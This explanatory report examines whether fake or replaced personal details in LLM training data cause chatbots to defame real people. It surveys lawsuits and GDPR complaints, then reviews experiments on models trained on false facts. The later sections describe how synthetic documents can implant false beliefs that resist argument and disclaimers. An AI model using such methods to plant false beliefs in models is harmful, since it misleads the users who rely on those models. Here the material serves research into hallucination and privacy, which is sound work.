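For most of these models, nobody outside the company can check how it treated personal details in the training data. OpenAI says that it filtered GPT-6 Astra's training data "to reduce personal information", without naming a method. It could have deleted the details or replaced them with visible placeholders or realistic fakes. Anthropic lists removing duplicates and classification among its methods for cleaning the training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but its account of that data doesn't include how it treated personal details.

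A model's answers don't reliably show how its training data was treated. Mistral-Small-24B had memorized nothing about 46 of Staufer's 100 lesser-known people, compared with 3 for the smaller Llama. When Staufer questioned it further about five of them, with hints from their Wikipedia pages, it produced only generalities. Staufer suggests that its developer may have filtered the training data or removed duplicates, but a different selection of web pages could also explain the result.

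Pythia is an exception among the models Staufer tested because its training text is public. A researcher could search that text for each person and separate the errors Pythia copied from the ones it invented. But no version of Pythia has been trained on the same text with fake personal details in place of real ones, so its error rate can't show how the replacement affects errors.

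## What do defamation and data-protection cases show about the cause?

In the best-known cases of chatbots making false statements about real people, no filing, ruling or company statement described below points to fake personal details in the training data as the cause. Many of the errors have simpler explanations. Sometimes the model had no information and invented an answer, gave someone another person's part in a true story, or combined unrelated search results. But the people who complain can't see the training text, so the cases can't rule out fake details as a contributing cause.

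Two of the cases in the table involve AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above ordinary search results.

| Subject | False statement | Did the system search the web? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters, US radio host | He embezzled money (ChatGPT) | No | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | He went to prison for bribery (ChatGPT) | No | He threatened to sue but dropped the matter |
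| Jonathan Turley, US law professor | A student accused him of harassment (ChatGPT) | No | He publicized the error but did not sue |
| Max Schrems, Austrian privacy campaigner | A wrong birth date (ChatGPT) | Not stated | Complaint pending in late 2025 |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen, private citizen in Norway | He murdered two of his sons (ChatGPT) | No | Complaint pending in November 2026 |
| Wolf River Electric, US solar company | The state sued it over its sales practices (AI Overview) | Yes | Company sued in March 2025; Google moved the case to federal court |
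| Robby Starbuck, US activist | He committed sexual assault and other crimes (several Google products) | Not established | Judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 |
| James Keene, US author | He is serving life for murder (AI Overview) | Yes | Judge allowed part of the case in September 2026; Keene amended his complaint in October |

People complain when a model falsely accuses them of murder or fraud, but rarely when it names the wrong employer, so these cases don't show how often models make mistakes.

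### What errors from replaced data would look like

Replacing details would produce a story that is true in outline but has the wrong dates, places or phone numbers, because existing tools change those and not the offences. Replacing names would attach a true account of a real crime to the wrong name, so searching newspapers for the crime would lead to the real culprit.

If training on fake details only made a model more likely to invent answers in general, the resulting false answers would look like any others, so no single case could show this effect.

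### Accusations about events that never happened

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes how several attempts failed before ChatGPT produced an invented summary. In that summary, the complaint accused Mark Walters, who had nothing to do with the real lawsuit, of fraud and embezzlement.

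Replaced data can't have supplied this story directly. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog, the version of ChatGPT that Riehl used had a cutoff date before the lawsuit began, so its training text contained no copy of the complaint for a developer to alter. The choice of Walters can also be explained without replaced data, because he was a media spokesperson for the foundation and his name was fairly likely to appear in a text about it.

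Other accusations arose without any document to summarize. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by an Austrian privacy group, mentions media reports of made-up harassment scandals and false bribery accusations. In the best-known harassment case, from 2023, law professor Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT for at least five examples of sexual harassment at American law schools, with quotations from newspapers. One example was a claim that Jonathan Turley, another law professor, had been accused of harassing a student on a class trip to Alaska. ChatGPT cited a 2018 Washington Post article, but there was no such article, trip or accusation. If name replacement had caused the error, the article would exist and name someone else. The request probably encouraged invention, because it demanded five examples whether or not the model had learned that many.

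Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case is harder to explain. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. It said the two boys died in a pond near his home in Trondheim in December 2020. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), nobody has ever accused him of a crime. However, Trondheim is his home town, he does have three sons, and the age gap between the boys in the answer was close to a real gap between his sons.

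The model could have produced the true details without having memorized anything about him. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that he had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, and that noyb released a screenshot of the answer but not the full conversation. His earlier messages may have contained clues. Trondheim is also one of Norway's largest cities, so it is a reasonable guess for a man with a Norwegian name. Many people ask chatbots about themselves, so a few will get invented stories that happen to match their lives, and those are the stories that make the news.

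Detail replacement is a poor explanation for the Holmen case. ChatGPT got his home town right but invented a murder. A tool that replaced personal details in a text about him would have changed the town, and it would not have added a murder.

Name replacement is harder to rule out. noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting Holmen's name with a murder. That search would also find nothing if a developer had replaced a real murderer's name with Holmen's in the training data, because the newspapers would still have the real name. A better check would be to look for the crime itself. Two brothers found dead in a pond would have been major news in Norway, and neither noyb nor The Decoder mentions such a case. The fake name would also have had to match, by chance, a real man who lived in the right city and had three sons.

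Max Schrems, who founded noyb, complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for him. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports that OpenAI told him it couldn't prevent this and, according to noyb, did not disclose what data had led to the date. His complaint is less dramatic but more relevant to replaced data, because birth dates are among the details that replacement tools change. A fake date in the training text could have caused the error, but so could an ordinary guess, as happened with Adam Kalai's birthday. Asking the same model many times would help to separate these explanations, since guesses should vary more than a learned date.

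### The right story with the wrong role

Brian Hood once worked for a subsidiary of Australia's central bank and reported that people there were bribing foreign officials. In 2023, when he was a mayor in Victoria, he learned that ChatGPT had produced text describing him as one of the culprits and claiming he had gone to prison, though he had never been charged. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot made a similar error about Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, presenting him as the perpetrator of crimes he had only written about.

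Training on true text can explain both errors. Articles about the bribery affair put Hood's name close to words such as "bribe" and "prison", and a model can learn this association without learning who did what. In a similar case, Hu and colleagues found that models chose the wrong scientist because a strong association outweighed a decisive fact.

Name replacement could have produced the error directly only if the software had drawn the name of Hood, the whistleblower, from a list of thousands and given it to a culprit in the same affair. It could conceivably have produced the error indirectly if a tool gave the culprits different fake names in each document but often missed "Hood" because it is also an ordinary English word. His would then be the only name that the training text consistently linked to the bribery. There is no evidence that this happened.

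James Keene's case also involves a change of role. Keene was in prison for a drug offence when the FBI recruited him to get a confession from Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, a story told in the television series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene says Google's AI Overviews cited Wikipedia in May 2025 when they stated that he was serving life without parole, and later stated that the sentence was for murdering three women. He says an Overview placed him in Butner, North Carolina, in June 2026.

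Hall, not Keene, is serving a life sentence in Butner. Google's system seems to have taken Hall's sentence from a story that mentioned both men and attributed it to Keene. Keene says the Wikipedia article didn't contain the claim about him, which is consistent with such a mix-up. The life sentence and the prison are real, so the error could have happened without any fake details.

According to the amended complaint, the Overviews in September 2026 included claims that Keene had received a ten-year sentence for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy and was a former drug "kingpin". Keene denies that he was a kingpin or was ever charged with a weapons offence. These claims are much closer to his real history than the murder claims, but they could still damage his reputation.

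### Errors that begin with search results

Keene's case shows that a system can search the web and still get a biography badly wrong. Wolf River Electric's customers began cancelling contracts in late 2024. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that, according to the company, former customers had read on Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit by Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. Some of Google's AI Overviews also named four Wolf River officers, who joined the company's lawsuit against Google. The plaintiffs say that Google's summary linked to numerous sources, none of which contained the accusation.

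A German court has made the clearest finding about how such errors arise. Its ruling, dated 28 May 2026 (PPC Land, *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*, 2026), concerned AI Overviews that connected two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) quotes a summary of the judgment, in which the court found that the AI had mixed up the publishers with other, genuinely dubious companies and had drawn connections that none of the linked pages contained.

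Confusion between people with the same name could produce errors much like those caused by replacing names in training data. None of the individuals in the table is a clear example, but replaced data would be hardest to detect in such cases. If a real fraudster's name had been replaced with "Greta Hollin", a model might call a real Greta Hollin a fraudster, and an investigator might assume that it had confused her with someone else of that name. The sign of a replaced name would be that the fraud was real but no convicted fraudster had ever been called Greta Hollin.

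Replacing personal details in training data can't change the web pages that a system retrieves later. If an Overview misreads a page, the page still contains the true names and details. When none of the linked pages contains the false claim, the model may have combined facts from several pages or added something it learned in training. The cases don't show which.

Another lawsuit, Murray v. Alphabet, concerns sex-crime allegations in an AI Overview about a Utah man. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again* notes that plaintiffs in such cases usually allege that the AI composed the accusation itself rather than repeated a false claim from the web. Their account of the cause may be right, but they have a legal reason to give it, because US law generally protects online services from liability for what other people write.

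A chatbot that searches the web can also repeat an error that another chatbot made without searching. After Turley wrote a newspaper column about ChatGPT's false accusation against him, Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated the accusation and cited his column as one of its sources.

### Many false stories about one man

Robby Starbuck's lawsuit contains the longest list of false statements. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) sets out 22 of them, dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. She had to assume at this stage that his allegations were true, but Google does not argue that any of the 22 is accurate.

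Google's AI generated several different criminal records for Starbuck. On 19 August it listed a conviction for violating a restraining order. On 9 October it listed a conviction for assault in 2001, and on 17 October it generated an account of him shooting a man in the leg and pleading guilty to reckless endangerment. It also invented an ex-wife. Starbuck says the AI made up its sources too.

If the model had learned one fake record about him, it would probably have repeated that record. Its stories changed, which suggests that no single version had a high probability, although the differences could also have come from different prompts or Google products. Name replacement is an even less likely explanation, because it would have had to give his unusual name to several different offenders.

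One false claim did recur across companies. Four times in August, Google's AI generated the claim that Starbuck had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A Meta chatbot had produced the same false claim, and Starbuck had sued Meta over it, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) notes that the two companies' false statements otherwise seem largely different. Replaced data could explain the match only if both companies had trained on text with the same fake history. More likely, both models associated a conservative activist with an event that often appears in text about such people, or they learned the claim from the same mistaken page.

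Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* that Google told the court Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate. Mind Matters (2025), which is critical of this defence, quotes Google's argument that Starbuck "himself elicited at least some" of the answers. Leading questions can draw out false answers, but "hallucination" only describes the result, and would apply equally to a model trained on true text and one trained on fakes.

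### Why a chatbot's own explanation is weak evidence

Starbuck also relies on the output of Google's AI about its own errors. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes a Gemini answer describing its "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about him. According to his complaint, the output of Google's AI also included claims that its errors came from a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him.

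A chatbot explains its errors the same way it produces any other answer, by choosing probable words to continue the conversation. After a series of accusing questions, a confession is a probable reply whether or not it is true. The model's weights contain no list of the documents that taught it a particular claim, and no record of other users' conversations. It would need access to Google's logs to give a reliable number of affected users, so a precise figure such as 2,843,917 may be invented.

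Models can also be wrong about much simpler things they have done. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. But its internal activity showed that one part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit.

Google made a related objection in court, arguing that Starbuck wants the judge to believe Google's AI is unreliable about him but truthful about its own motives. Adams replied that she couldn't assume the AI never told the truth. At this stage, Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible, and she thought it possible that the AI could examine its own programming and report on it accurately. She left the question open until the parties have gathered evidence.

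The same caution would apply if a chatbot's output attributed its errors to fake names in its training data. Starbuck's case now moves to discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other. If Google has records of how it treated personal details before training, they would be far better evidence of the cause than anything Gemini writes.

### Fault and disclaimers in American law

A defamation plaintiff in the United States usually has to show that the publisher was at fault. A private person such as Tennick generally has to prove negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

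Walters failed to prove that OpenAI was negligent or that he was harmed. The Georgia judge found no evidence of what a careful AI company should have done differently. Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent because OpenAI knew it could produce false information, but the judge said this argument would make the company liable for every error, however careful it had been. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made extensive efforts to reduce hallucination, and Walters offered no expert of his own. He also admitted that the false summary had caused him no actual damage. The court did not need to find out why the model produced his name to decide these issues.

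Evidence that a developer replaced personal details in its training data could strengthen a future defamation case. If the developer's software had left Tennick's real name beside a fake conviction, she could point to a specific, avoidable cause, which Walters could not. If a court considered her a public figure, she would still have difficulty proving actual malice, which requires that the person responsible for publishing the statement knew or suspected it was false. An engineer who runs replacement software knows that the resulting text contains false details, but not which ones a model will repeat or about whom.

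Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to mention replaced data if they suspect it. None do in the cases described here, but this is only weak evidence against it, because training text is secret and plaintiffs usually file complaints before they can demand documents.

Warnings about errors also affect who wins. AEI, an American think tank, quotes OpenAI's terms of service, which say users "must evaluate Output for accuracy". In Walters's case, the judge considered these warnings together with what Riehl already knew. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, doubted the summary and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact.

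Google has used the same argument with less success so far. Adams declined to consider its warnings because she had no evidence of what they said or who saw them. She also noted that under Delaware law, Starbuck does not have to show that anyone believed the statements. In Keene's case, according to Bot Mutiny, the court found that the parties disagreed about whether a warning had appeared. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) covers the September ruling that let his claim go forward. Keene says Google apologized to him privately for an "unknown error" in its AI platform. If that is accurate, Google either had not identified the cause or did not tell him.

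The Munich court rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly. Connor, writing for the German broadcaster DW, reports that the judges treated the Overview as a self-contained statement that gave readers no sign it might be unreliable. Google said it would appeal.

### Accuracy in European law

European data-protection law lets people complain to a regulator about inaccurate personal data without proving malice or damage to their reputation. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb argues that ChatGPT's answer about Holmen broke this rule, and that a warning about possible mistakes does not excuse it.

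It is less clear whether the rule applies to what is inside a model. noyb says the rule covers data a company holds internally as well as data it shows to users. But according to IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm*, Hamburg's data-protection authority considers that a language model holds no personal data, because it does not store texts in their original form. On that view, regulators should judge accuracy by what the whole product tells its users.

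Replaced data raises a separate problem because the false statement exists in a file before training. If a tool changes Tennick's birth date but misses her name, the developer holds a false statement about an identifiable woman, and the record isn't pseudonymised in the legal sense. That statement may be inaccurate personal data even if Hamburg is right about models. The developer could reply that accuracy under the article depends on the data's purpose, which here is to teach a model language. That argument would be less convincing if the model also answered questions about people. Neither of noyb's complaints raises the issue.

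The GDPR also gives people the right to know what data an organization holds about them. This could help test the suspicion about fake data, since a surrogate would be in the developer's training files, while an invented answer need not be stored anywhere. Schrems's request has not settled the question. OpenAI replied in June 2024, but noyb considered the reply incomplete.

Neither complaint has led to a decision. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that Schrems's complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, had reached the complaint-handling unit of Ireland's data-protection authority by January 2025. It was still pending late that year. Holmen filed his complaint in Norway in March 2025. Ireland's authority has since taken the lead on it too, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026.

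### Blocking answers about a name

noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false answer about Holmen and fine-tune its model to give accurate ones. According to BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI replied that the case involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. ChatGPT can now search the web when someone asks about a person, and noyb acknowledges that it has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. The new answer shows that search helped, but it reveals little about whether the model would still invent a crime without it.

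OpenAI's other remedy is to block answers. It told Schrems it could block data on certain prompts but could not correct his birth date. CPO Magazine's *Austrian GDPR Complaint Claims OpenAI Refuses to Correct Potentially Libelous ChatGPT Hallucinations* describes this as filtering or blocking requests connected with a name. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* likewise reports that a company can stop a chatbot from giving certain answers but cannot afterwards delete the data from the model.

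In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and David Mayer. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. Such a filter blocks true statements along with false ones, and affects everyone who has the name. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged. While the filter is on, users can't tell by asking the chatbot about Hood whether the model still associates him with taking part in the bribery.

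## What does a model learn in pretraining when personal details are fake?

Models trained on false facts usually repeat them when asked. In one experiment, a model trained on false facts about some people also made more errors about people whose facts hadn't been changed, but the experiment didn't include a comparison model trained on the same amount of true text. No published experiment appears to have trained matching models on raw, scrubbed and pseudonymized text and then asked them about real people. Until someone does this, theory and several partial tests are the best guide to what the results might be.

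### An illustration with 100 million birthdays

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a training text contains 100 million birthday statements. It gives the birthdays of 25 million people once each and those of another 15 million people, including Orla Tennick, five times each, so the singleton rate is 25%. With this much text, Kalai and colleagues' formula subtracts about 0.5 percentage points for the number of possible wrong dates and 1.5 points for chance. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore give a wrong birthday at least 23% of the time.

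| Treatment | Singleton rate | Minimum error rate on questions drawn from the treated text | What a model could learn about Tennick's birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw text) | 25% | 23% | The true date |
| Differential privacy | 25% | 23%, but probably much higher in practice | Probably nothing |
| Deletion | No statements left | Not defined | Nothing |
| Scrubbing, dates only | 0% | None | That a placeholder follows her name |
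| Consistent fake names | 25% | 23% | Nothing, because the date now belongs to one invented person |
| Fresh fake names | 100% | 98% | Nothing, because the date now belongs to five invented people |
| Consistent fake dates | 25% | 23%, counting the fake dates as correct | One false date, with high probability |
| Fresh fake dates | 25% | The formula does not apply | That she has a birthday, but not which date |

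Fresh fake names change the singleton rate most, because they turn all 100 million statements into singletons. More text processed this way would contain new invented names, and a model could only guess the birthdays paired with them. CuratorKIT's default settings produce text like this, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed the tool for fine-tuning data.

The 100% figure assumes that the tool never reuses a name. Combining 10,000 given names with 10,000 surnames gives 100 million full names. If the tool drew one at random for each statement, only about 37% of the statements would have a unique name. The others would give several birthdays for the same name, and the theorem doesn't cover questions with more than one right answer.

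Fake dates on real names do more direct harm. If Tennick gets the same fake date in every mention, the model learns a single false date for him or her. If each of the five mentions gets a new fake date, a model that memorized them all would put about a fifth of its probability on each. If it had instead learned from millions of other people that the date in one mention doesn't predict the date in the next, it would spread its probability almost evenly over the year. Either model would be wrong about 364 times in 365, however assertive its wording.

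Placeholders act like abstentions in the formula. Kalai and colleagues ignore "I don't know" answers when they count singletons, and "Orla Tennick was born on [DATE]" has a similar effect. If a tool blanks every date, the singleton rate is zero and a calibrated model doesn't have to invent anything. If it misses 3% of the dates at random, the singleton rate is 2.7% and the minimum error rate is under 1%. But a model trained on this text would tend to produce the placeholder itself, which fine-tuning would have to turn into "I don't know". If the tool blanks the names as well, the model can't learn from the text how to answer a question about a named person.

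The minimum of 23% holds for any training method, including differentially private training. With that method, the actual rate would probably be much higher, because the model would rarely learn a fact from five mentions.

### What the theorem leaves open

These percentages describe the treated text. The 98% for fresh fake names is an error rate on questions about invented people, whom few users will ask about. Applying it to Tennick assumes that a model responds to an unfamiliar real name as it would to an unfamiliar invented one. That assumption is reasonable, since nothing about the names shows which are real, but it isn't part of the proof.

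Even if the assumption is right, using fake names is worse than deleting all the statements about Tennick only if it makes the model more likely to guess. With either method, the model would know equally little about her birthday, and a guess would be wrong just as often.

The proof also relies on true training text. Some researchers define a hallucination as a false statement, others as one the training text doesn't support. Kalai and colleagues point out that their result covers both definitions, because true training text can't support a false statement. With consistent fake dates, the model's answer about Tennick is a hallucination only under the first definition, because it is false but five training documents support it. The researchers call copied errors "garbage in, garbage out" and don't analyze them mathematically, but they note that later training reduces some of them, such as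 common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Later training is unlikely to correct Tennick's date, because a developer who fine-tunes the model has no reason to know that it is wrong.

True biographies also teach the habit of giving exact dates. In the example's raw text, the first mention of each person's birthday gives a date the model could not have predicted. In one pass through the text, this happens in 40 million of the 100 million statements. A true date and a fake one have the same effect on the weights at that point, because both are arbitrary. Giving each person one fake birthday and using it throughout leaves the number at 40 million.

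If each mention of a birthday gets a new fake date, the number of statements in which the model has to guess rises from 40 million to all 100 million. The model can no longer use a date it has already learned, so remembering a birthday never helps it. That could make it guess more readily, or just make it worse at remembering, and the theory isn't enough to tell which. The difference between 40% and 100% may not matter much if 40 million examples are already enough to teach the model to guess.

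### False facts about real people

In an early experiment, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on false facts about real people and measured how much it got wrong afterwards. Their paper, *RESTOR*, studies how to remove the effects of bad training data. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 people with Wikidata entries, including the footballer Ronaldinho and the actor Isla Fisher, and replaced true values with plausible false ones. GPT-4 then wrote 3,000 short passages, each containing five false facts about one person. Each false fact appeared in about 60 passages.

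The researchers continued pretraining Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on these passages. They tested it by showing it five sample questions with answers about other people, then asking about one of the 50 people. The model answered three times, and GPT-3.5 judged whether most of its answers were acceptable.

They also varied how much unrelated true information each passage contained, such as facts about countries and companies. In another test, they gave the model false facts about only 25 of the people and asked about all 50. These were the results:

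| What the added training text contained | People in the questions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts about 50 people, with nothing else | The same 50 | 65.8% | 61.5% |
| False facts about 50 people, with the most unrelated true facts | The same 50 | 65.8% | 44.5% |
| False facts about 25 people | The same 25 | 66.3% | 48.7% |
| False facts about 25 people | The other 25 | 65.0% | 50.3% |
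| Real Wikipedia passages with five people's names in place of others | The same five | 67.3% | 30.9% |

The false facts did more damage when they were surrounded by true ones. Rezaei and colleagues suggest this happened because the passages became longer and more varied. Pseudonymized text also places false details in documents that are mostly true.

The drop for the other 25 people is the best available evidence for the third step in the suspected chain, in which a model applies what it learned from fake details to people whose records nobody altered. The researchers think the model learned something false about whole categories of fact, such as occupations, as well as about particular people. In one example, a model trained on false facts gave Nelson Mandela's occupation as "musician".

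But this evidence has a serious gap because the researchers did not train a second model on the same number of passages with the true facts. Part of the drop could therefore come from the extra training itself. Awkward passages that jump between a person's occupation and the anthem of the Netherlands might have reduced accuracy even if every fact had been true. The sample questions all had answers, which encouraged the model to answer. The test therefore shows that models replaced right answers with wrong ones, but not that they guessed where they would otherwise have declined. The automatic judge agreed with a human check on 94 of 100 answers, but it rejected the Bharat Ratna as one of Mandela's awards, although India did give it to him.

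The last row of the table shows a severe case of name collision. The researchers took 3,107 passages based on Wikipedia and replaced common names with the names of five real people. "John" and "George" became Quincy Jones, and "Beyoncé" and "Madonna" became Jacques Cousteau. In one passage, Cousteau, a French ocean explorer, gives a Golden Globe-nominated performance in *Dreamgirls*. The model's accuracy about these five people fell by more than half.

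Ordinary name replacement wouldn't attribute details from this many other people's lives to one real person. But the passages were true except for the names, so the experiment shows that replacing names alone can make a model much less accurate about a real person who has one of the fake names.

One unlearning method, applied after training on the false facts, brought accuracy back to between 62% and 65% without using any correct information about the 50 people. The false facts had apparently hidden the true ones without erasing them. After the name replacement, though, none of the three methods the researchers tried made much difference.

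### How firmly a false fact takes hold

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a model trained on a false fact uses it beyond answering direct questions about it. For each of 24 false facts, ranging from plausible to absurd, the researchers had a language model write about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true and gave supporting detail. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model that had already been fine-tuned as a chatbot, on each fact's documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. One of the false facts, about a real person, was that the golfer Dustin Johnson had rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022.

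The models used most of the false facts in related tasks. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, a model could use the wrong temperature when it wrote a recipe page or code for an oven. The models also stuck to most of the false facts through four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions. A model gave the false answer only slightly less often when told that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. Giving another model more time to reason had almost no effect.

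Models learned false facts less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge, as a false law of gravity does. The most plausible false facts were the hardest to tell from real knowledge, and a simple program trained to find false facts from a model's internal activity missed them. A fake birthday for a private person is as plausible as a false fact can be, because the model has learned nothing that contradicts it.

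However, Tennick's birthday would not appear in 40,000 documents. A consistent fake date in five or fifty documents would have much less support, and these results don't show how few are enough for a model to learn it.

False facts also affect some uses more than others. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and compared them with matching models trained on true ones. When asked directly, the models trained on false documents chose the false answer in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In a game where a fact about a capital city determined which card to choose, they chose the card that matched the false fact only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the models trained on true documents. If the same holds for facts about people, a fake birthday for Tennick would do the most harm when someone asks for the date directly.

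Tian and Rizoiu also used a false claim that had circulated on Facebook, about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Models trained on the posts sometimes failed to reproduce the inflated number of arrests but still produced the claim that police had arrested people for arson. When the researchers kept the number at 24 and changed only the wording, misleading wording still led to that claim. A model may therefore retain the outline of a story better than its details. If it were trained on text with replaced names, it might fail to reproduce the year of Greta Hollin's fraud but still describe a real woman of that name as a fraudster.

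### Does it help to label the text as false?

A developer might try to prevent this by marking pseudonymized documents as partly fictional. Osborne and colleagues' program puts such a notice at the top of each clinical file. Slocum and colleagues tested similar disclaimers that the documents were false, but these weakened the model's belief only in the most absurd facts. So a notice would probably do little to stop a model from learning a fake birthday, at least if many documents repeated it.

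A different type of marker may be more useful. Slocum and colleagues generated documents to teach models a false fact, put a short tag before each one, and mixed in ordinary web pages. Without these measures, the models brought up the fact in answers to unrelated questions. The tag didn't mark anything as false, and the models still learned the fact. The tag may have helped keep the fact out of unrelated answers, but the researchers don't describe its effect separately from that of the web pages. Nobody has reported using such a tag to keep a model from applying habits learned from pseudonymized text to real people.

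### When the training text contradicts itself

Replacing a date with a new fake one each time produces contradictions, and so does changing a detail in some documents but missing it in others. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes how a model trained on contradictory facts may either pick at random among several answers with similar probabilities or give the most frequent one.

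Suppose ten documents mention Tennick's birthday, and a tool replaces the date in five of them. If the tool uses the same fake date each time, a model that matches these frequencies gives the true date and the fake date a probability of one half each. If the tool uses a different fake date each time, the true date still gets one half but each fake gets only a tenth, so the true date is clearly the most probable answer. Using different fakes would make the model more accurate about Tennick in this case, but it would also fail to protect her privacy.

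*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) examined how models process such contradictions. The researchers continued the pretraining of four models, each with up to four billion parameters, on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that differed in only one fact, either the university or the employer. The researchers trained a second version of each model on the same biographies without the contradictory copies, then measured how certain each version's prediction of the disputed fact was at every layer.

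In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the two versions became more certain at the same rate until about layer 40. The version without contradictions then became almost completely certain, while the other became less certain as some of its probability moved to competing answers. The other three models showed the same pattern. This fits the prediction that contradictory fakes spread a model's probability. The result doesn't show that the model would express doubt in words, because the task was only to complete a sentence such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of".

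Models can sometimes filter out errors that follow no pattern. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports on models trained from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The models tended to favor the correct solutions when the errors were random, but not when the errors followed a consistent false rule. The paper's proposed explanation is that an error is harder for a model to learn if nothing in the problem predicts it.

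Models can't filter out fresh fake birthdays in the same way. The correct answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, but Tennick's true birthday is as arbitrary as the fakes, so a model has no basis for preferring it unless it appears more often.

### The closest thing to a direct test

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. Their goal was to build models that rely on the documents a user supplies instead of on remembered facts, not to protect privacy. They replaced the names of people, places, organizations and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184, and left dates and numbers alone. They then trained pairs of small models (135 million to 3 billion parameters) from scratch on up to 20 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on the raw text and the other on the placeholder version,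 with everything else the same.

Training on placeholders nearly eliminated factual recall. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens of raw text answered 33.8% of the questions in LAMA, a test of simple facts, without any supporting documents. A counterpart trained on text with placeholders answered 3.7%. Some loss was inevitable because the researchers also put placeholders in the questions, and a question about where PERSON184 was born can't be answered. But they report an equally low score when the questions contained real names. The software had missed 10% to 13% of the names in the training text, but these were not enough for the models to learn many facts.

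In a smaller training run, replacing half of the names that the researchers' software found lowered the average score on two tests of recall from 34.1% with raw text to 20.9%. Replacing all of them lowered it to 2.9%.

Placeholder training also made the models more cautious. When they could search Wikipedia before answering questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the placeholder model gave an answer unsupported by its search results 13.2% of the time, compared with 21.5% for the raw-text model. The placeholder model also searched more often. When both models received search results automatically, it abstained on 19% of the questions and the raw-text model on 11%. This supports the idea that placeholders discourage guessing, at least when a model has documents to check.

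In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues describe another model, whose training was closer to pseudonymization. They replaced each name in the training text with a randomly chosen name of the same type, so a person became another person and a city another city. The table compares this model with the other two, all trained on 10 billion tokens. Lower calibration error is better.

| Training text | Score on Natural Questions with search results | Calibration error | LAMA score without documents |
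|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 35.7 | 0.115 | 27.3% |
| Names swapped at random | 38.1 | 0.104 | Not reported |
| Placeholders | 44.9 | 0.083 | 2.1% |

The model trained on swapped names was slightly better calibrated than the one trained on raw text, which is mild evidence that fake names don't make models overconfident in general. Hiding random words from the model during training improved calibration by about half as much, so the benefit may have little to do with names.

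The important figure is missing from the last column. The researchers don't report how the model trained on swapped names answered without documents, or how often it abstained. The suspicion concerns this case, because a model with search results can find the answer in them. The researchers also don't report results for questions about people separately from other questions. Even for the placeholder models, the recall tests count right answers but don't distinguish invented answers from refusals.

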